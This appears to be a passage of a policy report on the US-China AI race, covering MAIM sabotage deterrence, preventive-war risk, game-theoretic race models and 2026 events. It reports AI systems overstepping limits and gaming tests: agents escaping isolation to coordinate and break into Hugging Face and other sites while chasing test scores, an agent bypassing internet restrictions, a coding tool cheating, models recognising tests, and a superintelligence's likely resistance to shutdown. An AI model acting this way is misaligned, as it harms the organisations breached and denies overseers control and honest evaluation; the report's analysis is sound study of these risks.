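The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack. The resemblance is limited, because under MAD a country holds back its weapons unless it is attacked, while under MAIM it attacks first when it sees a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also want MAIM to last only for some years, until governments can verify each other's AI work by other means, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

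### Seeing the danger in time

For MAIM to work, a government has to know when its rival has crossed a red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubts that a government could know this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond once it began.

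Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. The slow effects of automated research so far support this. But even a slow recursion could be hard to detect. Satellite images can reveal a data centre and help estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether its chips are being used to design a new model or answer customers' questions. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Even researchers who could test GLM-5.2 freely estimated that it was anywhere from four months to a year behind American models. An intelligence agency assessing a secret model would have far less evidence.

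Spies inside the company could find out more. They are probably the best answer to the visibility problem, but they depend on the company's security staying bad. If American laboratories improved their security as much as Aschenbrenner wants, China would find it harder to steal their models, but also harder to be sure the laboratories were not close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a blackout is a sudden event that both governments would notice, whereas companies are handing over their research to AI gradually. The two governments could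 easily disagree about when that became a recursion.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country would lose its programme whether it gave in to its rival's threat or the rival carried it out, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Abecassis likewise thinks sabotage would do too little harm to a determined country to deter it.

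Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. They argue that if rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, a developer would have a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting its data centres would also cost money that it could otherwise spend on research, and a country that ignored every warning would show that its intentions were hostile. This is a reasonable defence of a way to slow a rival down, but that is less than the name implies.

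In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He says neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This does not contradict Hendrycks and Khoja, because data centres can be easy to find but too numerous to destroy. Sabotaging one training run would take much less force, but the developer could repair the damage and start again. Mazarr also points out that the first country to build superintelligence might use it to block the attack, which gives a country another reason to hurry.

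In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. They also doubt that MAIM could work like nuclear deterrence, because retaliation would be unreliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn months into an overwhelming lead, and that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. They are right that a company may fear sabotage without knowing who will commit it. But attackers who can stay anonymous have less to fear, and governments may sabotage projects that pose no real danger.

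The most serious objection to MAIM concerns escalation. Rehman and colleagues expect each government to study the other's AI programme with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would cause these tensions, with or without MAIM. Root's game-theory model lends them some support, because in it the two countries' incentives lead to mutual sabotage. But a government that adopted MAIM as policy would have to prepare its attacks in advance, for instance by planting malicious software in its rival's power stations. The rival could not tell whether the software was there to stop an AI project or to win a war.

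### Whether governments would strike

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Zachary Burdette's group at RAND at the other. The group's view is summarized in the title of a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two others, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

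*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that make leaders more willing to fight a preventive war, either to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Clark (2025) summarises the result in *Import AI 430*, writing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The paper offers a framework for judging the risk, but nobody has yet been able to test it on a real AI crisis.

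Games offer some evidence of how people might behave. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which players act as governments, including those of China and the United States, and as technology companies. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The game shows that intelligent people find the case for a preventive attack persuasive when they play a losing government. But players risk nothing by starting a war, and a game that ends in an afternoon may encourage dramatic moves.

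#### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The historical evidence is better, though none of it concerns AI. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. In each case the attacker feared that its enemy might acquire nuclear weapons, so governments sometimes act on the logic of the commitment problem. But none of the bombed countries had nuclear weapons yet, while China and the United States both do, so either could respond to an attack in ways that Iraq and Syria could not.

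In the most relevant case, the United States considered destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but did not attack. President Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July 1963, but Khrushchev was not interested in joint action. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

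The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, even though the programme had only a few main sites and China could not have replied with nuclear weapons. In August 1964, American intelligence analysts wrongly thought that China was unlikely to test a bomb before the end of the year, and they expected a plutonium bomb when China was building a uranium one. If the United States misjudged a programme that depended on large, unusual factories, it could well misjudge one that consists mainly of software.

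Hendrycks and colleagues cite this episode because it shows that a great power seriously considered a preventive attack. Johnson's decision not to attack fits the sceptics' view better. But it is weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed its survival was at stake, because Johnson's advisers did not think a Chinese bomb would let China dominate the United States.

#### The risk of nuclear war

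The appeal of a limited strike depends on how bad leaders think nuclear war would be compared with subjugation. Suppose the country in the earlier example, which expects 25 points if it waits, could preserve an even balance, worth 50 points, by striking its rival's data centres, unless the strike led to a nuclear war. If its leaders thought nuclear war was no worse than losing the whole 100-point stake, they would gain by striking as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 50 percent. If they valued nuclear war at minus 1,000 points, they would gain only if the chance was below about 2.4 percent.

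Patell and Guest warn that leaders who feared for their country's existence might accept the risk of nuclear war. The argument that superintelligence means permanent subjugation is dangerous even if false, because it makes war look less bad by comparison.

A strike on data centres could lead indirectly to an existential catastrophe, either by growing into a nuclear war from which humanity never recovered or by prompting the attacked country to rush to build superintelligence and lose control of it. Humanity might well recover even from a large nuclear war, so a preventive attack is better established as a catastrophic risk than as an existential one.

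### Which country might attack

China is the more likely attacker while it trails, but it has reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. A strike would interrupt the research that China hoped to copy, and Chinese companies that distil American models would lose their source. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

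Chinese leaders might also not believe that superintelligence is coming. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely and to have the spies to do it, but reports that influential people in China are more often sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Such scepticism would make a preventive attack less likely. But if the sceptics were wrong, Chinese leaders might change their minds suddenly, with little time left to do anything except attack.

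If China led, the United States would face the same temptation to attack. CNAS, which wants Washington to rehearse an intervention, also advises it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would be much safer than bombing and, if successful, would close the gap rather than just delay China. The United States can also slow China peacefully by withholding chips, as it does now, while China mostly lacks a peaceful way to slow the United States.

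The leader might attack as well. Mueller notes that a country that had built AGI might use force to keep others from catching up, and the American plans of 1963 had the same aim. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949. Democratic leaders might show the same restraint with superintelligence, but a rival would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

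Hendrycks and Khoja think that a third country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models. Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China and less chance of catching up in AI.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons other than the AI gap, but the gap could still add targets to it. As Mueller points out, once a war has begun, either side might attack its opponent's AI industry to weaken the opponent or force it to give in.

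The gap could also add to China's reasons for moving against Taiwan. A blockade that stopped TSMC's production would set back future American models more than the loss of a single data centre. Because Chinese leaders already claim the island, they could present the blockade as a question of sovereignty without mentioning AI.

A blockade, however, would work slowly as a preventive attack, because American companies would keep the chips they already have. A project months away from superintelligence could carry on. Taiwan makes sense as a target only for a government that expects the race to last for years. Such a government would also have less reason to be desperate, and an invasion of Taiwan could bring the United States into the war at once. The AI gap could plausibly influence the timing of an invasion, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

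American leaders might still interpret an invasion of Taiwan as an attempt to destroy their lead in AI, which would give them another reason to fight for the island even if Beijing only wanted territory. The danger would shrink as American companies bought more of their chips from factories elsewhere, but Taiwan might then worry that Washington had less reason to defend it.

### What leaders believe

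Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI. In her view, countries blunder into crises because they misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Korea, Berlin and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Governments can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in private code and data. Commercial developers may also alarm a foreign government by doing things their own government did not plan.

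She concludes from this that a faster race could be safer, because it would shorten the uncertain period. She also hopes that AGI would help governments predict how a crisis might develop. Her argument assumes that outsiders can see how well models perform and how much compute developers use. That assumption may not hold, since a company in a hurry has good reasons to hide its best work. She acknowledges this problem, noting that a country that is open about its progress may lose ground to a more secretive one.

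Powell's work also suggests that better information prevents wars that start from a mistake but cannot solve a commitment problem. China would have a stronger motive to attack if it were certain that the United States would have a decisive advantage in six months than if it were unsure. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* similarly says that uncertainty might increase the pressure for preventive action but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. Openness would help most if it showed that neither country was close to a decisive lead.

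Mueller also stresses what leaders believe. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Leaders would still have to conclude that attacking was a good idea, and deterrence has usually persuaded them that it was not. One exception was Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war against the United States because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Chinese leaders might reason the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in AI.

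He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The advice is hard to follow in the United States, where companies talk up AGI to attract investors and are heard more on the subject than the government. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the problem a trap, because officials must understand how powerful AI might become in order to prepare for it, but that understanding may make them more inclined to go to war over it. It would be more practical to stop promising "overwhelming" superiority over China, as Clark's own company has done, than to keep officials ignorant, since they could learn the truth at the worst possible moment.

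### Making an attack less attractive

A country can discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. It can hide its data centres, defend them, spread them out or build spare ones. The United States has an advantage because it has so many data centres. Mueller warns that protection is expensive and that an attacker will look for whatever remains exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, nevertheless centre their strategy on resilience. They want the United States to have an AI industry that could keep operating after an attack, so that an attacker would gain little.

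This conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to protect their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. That advice makes sense if superintelligence could arrive suddenly, because a rival that saw its last chance to attack disappearing might strike before the defences were ready. Mazarr expects AI to become superhuman gradually, in some fields long before others, so that no country could gain complete control at a single moment. If he is right, there would be no last chance to attack, and resilience would be safer than vulnerability. The evidence from 2026 fits Mazarr's view better, though it comes from systems much weaker than the ones in dispute.

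A threat to destroy the attacker's AI in return would be a poor deterrent, although threatening retaliation costs less than protection. A country losing the race might welcome an exchange in which both sides lost their AI industries, because the leader would lose more. If each country destroyed half of the other's compute, for example, the lead of the five big American cloud companies over China would fall from about 8.7 million H100-equivalents to about 4.35 million. The leader would have to threaten something else that its rival values. That threat would be hard to believe if the original attack was small, and useless if nobody could tell who carried it out.

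Mueller also considers rewards, such as joint research, trade in technology or openness about military plans, which would make peace more attractive than war. These can conflict with defence, since sharing technology with a rival may also help it to attack. Other measures, such as better methods of identifying attackers or spare capacity to keep AI services running after an attack, have few such drawbacks because they would strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

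Mazarr combines several of these ideas in a proposal he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each improved its intelligence gathering, kept up in AI and strengthened its infrastructure. He accepts that the promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

### Promises of restraint

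Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could make such promises believable. They define "trampling" as using AI to end another country's existence as an independent state, and they ask how Washington could show that it would not do this even if it could. They think a believable promise would serve American interests, since a war with China would be very damaging even if the United States won.

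One method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. But a penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a country with a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments would no longer be able to. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which is another instance of the commitment problem.

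A promise can also fail because leaders change. A sincere president might become more ambitious once domination was within reach, and the next president may want to dominate. A rival would have to trust every future American government.

A stronger method is to make trampling difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest consider options such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to keep AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who may authorise a war. China would need a way to check that the United States had done these things and could not quietly undo them. Patell and Guest admit that if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, the available measures would probably not fully reassure China.

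China is unlikely to be certain, however, and restraint then becomes more practical. To expect trampling, its leaders would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that it will use it to destroy China's independence. If they thought each of these was 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance of all three would be

0.8³ = 51 percent.

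If American measures reduced the last figure from 80 to 40 percent, the total would fall to 26 percent. In the earlier example, the trailing country was better off attacking only when the chance of decline was above 37.5 or 75 percent, depending on the bargain it expected. A promise that China only half believed could therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

If China expected to catch up within eight months, it would need to trust the United States to keep its promise only for that long. But if automated research made the American lead grow, the promise would have to hold for much longer, and American leaders would have more power to break it.

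## The case that racing over the gap leads to loss of control

Both countries could lose to an AI system that its developers cannot control, even if neither attacks the other. People who fear this outcome care less about which country leads than about how they compete. They think a race makes misalignment more likely, and that a misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to the winner as to the loser.

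Ordinary training methods can produce misalignment. Developers train models with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn them. The rewards also depend on a model's behaviour rather than its motives, so a model with the wrong goals could behave well in training and badly afterwards. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably also resist attempts to switch it off, since it could achieve almost nothing once off.

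### How competition could weaken safety

Rendall and colleagues start from the claim that unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI. A race would leave less time for alignment research and draw money and researchers away from it. It would also encourage secrecy, which would prevent outsiders from judging the risks developers were taking and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

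Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that American companies were already cutting corners in 2025. Companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months, but now outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better methods explain some of this change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more faults before release. He points out that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and that Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

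His evidence is about companies, and he infers that countries will behave the same way once their armed forces depend on AI. That is plausible, but governments are slower and more cautious buyers than consumers.

Fear of defeat could make leaders reckless as well as hasty. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. The least cautious developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

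1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent.

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could afford the compute for a frontier model, so the number of developers who matter today is much smaller.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage should worry more about loss of control, though they take no position on how likely it is. The sudden leap that such an advantage requires would also make AI harder to control. Methods that worked on last month's system might fail on a far more capable one, and nobody would have time to develop new ones. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects such a leap, but it has less force against people who want a lead for economic reasons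 and expect gradual progress.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of corner-cutting on safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

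Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and both know these numbers. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.5. The leader wins only if

0.8 − s > 0.5, so s < 0.3.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is about 70 percent. If its lead were 0.7 instead of 0.3, it could choose a safety level of almost 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 30 percent.

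Whether the rival would really take no precautions depends on how much the teams dislike each other. In the model, a team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e points if another team builds a safe AI. The number e is the team's enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the trailing team loses nothing by abandoning safety. When e is lower, the trailing team would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. The leader's safety level then settles at

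s = lead ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but its expected score would then be at most 0.3 points. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, so the rival has no reason to try.

Halving the enmity thus reduces the race's danger exactly as much as doubling the lead does. Americans who describe a Chinese victory as no better than extinction are assuming an enmity of 1, the most dangerous value that Armstrong and colleagues consider. So are Chinese leaders who see an American victory that way.

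The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. A lead of 0.3 does not correspond to any number of months. The teams in the model choose their precautions only once, so they cannot learn from a small accident before they cause a large one. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, but a way to align AI with little delay would help both countries at once.

### What rivals know about each other

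Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum called μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, in percent:

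| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A leader that knows its rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing gains only a slightly better chance of winning by giving up some safety. Neither full nor partial information is consistently safer than the other. Full information is safer when enmity is low and skill matters little, because a team that knows only that it is weak may take unnecessary risks.

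The result seems to conflict with Kreps's argument that openness about AI progress would make the world more stable. But she was mainly concerned with wars that start from a misunderstanding, while Armstrong and colleagues studied accidents. Knowing that a rival is only four months behind could calm a country's generals but alarm its AI developers. Complete ignorance is no longer possible anyway, because both countries' public models appear on the same benchmarks every month.

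More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and full information, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. The contest between the United States and China is really among a dozen or so companies, and some of the fiercest competition is between companies in the same country.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

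Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams are already racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a country's choice of whether to race. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophes such as misaligned AI or war. If only one accelerates, the other still builds AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

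Accelerating alone is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 points, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 80 = 16 points. The table shows what each country can expect when the shared cost is below and above that figure:

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
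| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but when both accelerate, each gets 50 points instead of the 60 it would get if both were cautious. With a cost of 30, it is a coordination game. Each country will be cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious, and will accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, so the countries mainly need a way to trust each other.

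Katzke and Futerman call the second situation a trust dilemma and think that a race to superintelligence is one, because the harm from war, loss of control and domestic tyranny would be so great. Abraham and colleagues leave the question open. Nobody knows the value of c, so the countries' choices depend on what their leaders believe about it. Leaders who dismiss loss of control as science fiction will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma even if they are not.

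The model is too pessimistic about a country that slows down alone, because it assumes that one reckless country creates all of the danger and a second adds none. If the harm were instead 30 when one country accelerates and 60 when both do, two accelerating countries would each get nothing, while a cautious country facing an accelerating rival would still get 14. Caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This assumption seems more realistic for accidents in testing or deployment, where each careless developer adds its own risk, than for a single superintelligence that could overpower everyone.

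Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. Take the first column again, where accelerating alone gains a country 6 points when AGI arrives. Suppose caution earns it 2 points a year more than acceleration in the meantime, for example because customers trust its products. If each country sticks to one strategy, and p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given year, both will stay cautious as long as

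6 × (1 − p) < 2 × p, so p > 75 percent.

Restraint would fail once the two countries thought AGI had more than a 25 percent chance of arriving within a year. An agreement is therefore easier to reach while AGI still seems distant. If accelerating brought greater benefits in the meantime, as many companies seem to believe, each country would have to threaten to start racing if the other cheated.

That threat works only if cheating can be detected. Brundage suggests tracking the most advanced chips, which come from a few factories, and accounting for how large data centres use them until the amount of unexplained computing is acceptably small. Nobody can tell from outside what the chips are doing, so inspectors would also need special hardware or software to check their use without exposing trade secrets. Developing these tools could take years.

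### The claim that a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner accepts that AI could escape control and treats this as a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argues that a leading country could use part of its lead for extra alignment work during the most dangerous period, whereas a country with a rival close behind would have to hurry.

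In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster falls as the lead grows, which partly supports him. But the model's leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real company could use that time to train a better model or win more customers, and a government could use it to build weapons.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a wide American lead might provoke China into a preventive attack. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and would leave no margin for safety. A wide lead would allow time for safety only if the trailing country either did not understand the stakes or trusted the leader.

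Rendall and colleagues add that the leader's government must want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024, before that administration took office, so he may have had a different government in mind. His argument still requires every government that holds office during the critical years to want to use the lead for safety.

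The United States' lead over China gives American companies time to improve safety only if they slow down together. That lead is perhaps four to eight months, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models had the same score on Epoch AI's index in October. If OpenAI stopped work for four months to improve its safety, it would lose ground to Anthropic and Google long before a Chinese company caught up.

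### What happened in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had promised to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Aschenbrenner could cite this as evidence that a lead allows a developer to be cautious. But it supports Brundage's point at least as well, because a company known for its concern about safety weakened its promise under competitive pressure.

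An incident soon tested the new policy. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

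On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents also got into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

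People could still stop the agents in these incidents, so the incidents were not loss of control in the sense that matters for existential risk. They do show that agents can pursue a high score in ways their developers never intended, and can coordinate while doing so. It is less clear whether competition was to blame. Careless set-ups played a part, and hurried companies are more likely to be careless, but a developer without rivals might have made the same mistakes.

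Both companies then slowed some of their work:

| Date in 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training runs aimed at products for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools |
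| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describe the August measures. The September pause followed another escape. An agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

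The pauses are evidence against the bleakest predictions about racing. OpenAI stopped even though it had no clear lead over Anthropic, and shelving a finished model is expensive. But the companies acted only after something had gone wrong, and the August pauses were brief. Two weeks is about 6 to 12 percent of the American lead over China. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, and the next escape happened less than three weeks later.

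On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for a more deliberate slowdown, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, the industry coordinating its pace of progress, and governments cooperating worldwide. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators may find dangers sooner, but admitting them does not slow a company down much. Coordinating the pace would, but neither company promised to slow down alone. Their behaviour fits the coordination game better than the prisoner's dilemma, because both said they would prefer a slower race and each was waiting for the others.

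Not everyone shares that preference. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of regulation, including the administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

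The events of 2026 therefore only weakly support the claim that a lead improves safety. The United States had a lead all year, but its government declined to use any of it for safety. Companies used a few weeks of it, mostly after their agents had broken into other people's computers.

### Chinese developers and regulators

If the models of racing are right, the trailing country has the stronger reason to neglect safety, and for now that country is China. Open weights make its developers' mistakes harder to undo. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty model from its servers, but Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded. But anyone can study an open model, and researchers might find faults that its developer missed.

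Comparisons of safety practices rate some American companies above their Chinese competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. None of the eight scored above a D for preparing to control superhuman AI. The grades are now a year old, and they rely heavily on what companies publish, which penalises Chinese developers that answer to regulators in private.

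China's rules are more binding than America's. Since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Newer rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026. But the authorities designed these rules largely to control what AI tells the public, so a model could satisfy all of them and still try to deceive its developer.

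Official Chinese warnings have a similar emphasis. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of cyberattacks, data leaks, and threats to political and ideological security, according to ABC News. He gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. China's leaders say they want to control AI's risks and establish a global framework for governing it, but also that China should develop AI faster, and American leaders send equally mixed signals.

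The breaches described above all involved American models. Chinese companies may have had fewer such accidents because their agents are less capable, or they may have disclosed fewer. An incident at a Chinese laboratory might stay secret for a long time if officials considered it embarrassing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people linked to the United States. If Chinese leaders came to believe the story, they might start racing.

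A Chinese lead would raise the same questions about safety as an American one. The Chinese government could probably order its companies to slow down together more easily than the US government could, which would let it use a national lead for safety work. But Chinese developers would find it harder than American ones to object publicly if their government ordered them to hurry.

### The dialogue between the two governments

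The United States and China agreed in late September to discuss AI regularly and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

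In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

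Trump and Xi were due to develop the channel further at a summit on 18 and 19 November. Just before the summit, the dialogue had produced a forum, a promised hotline and a plan to compare testing methods, but no limit on what either country's companies could train or release. It was not even clear what would count as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

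If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could use a hotline to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, though Beijing might not believe it. Washington could do this only once it knew about the incident, and OpenAI took a week to recognise the July agents as its own.

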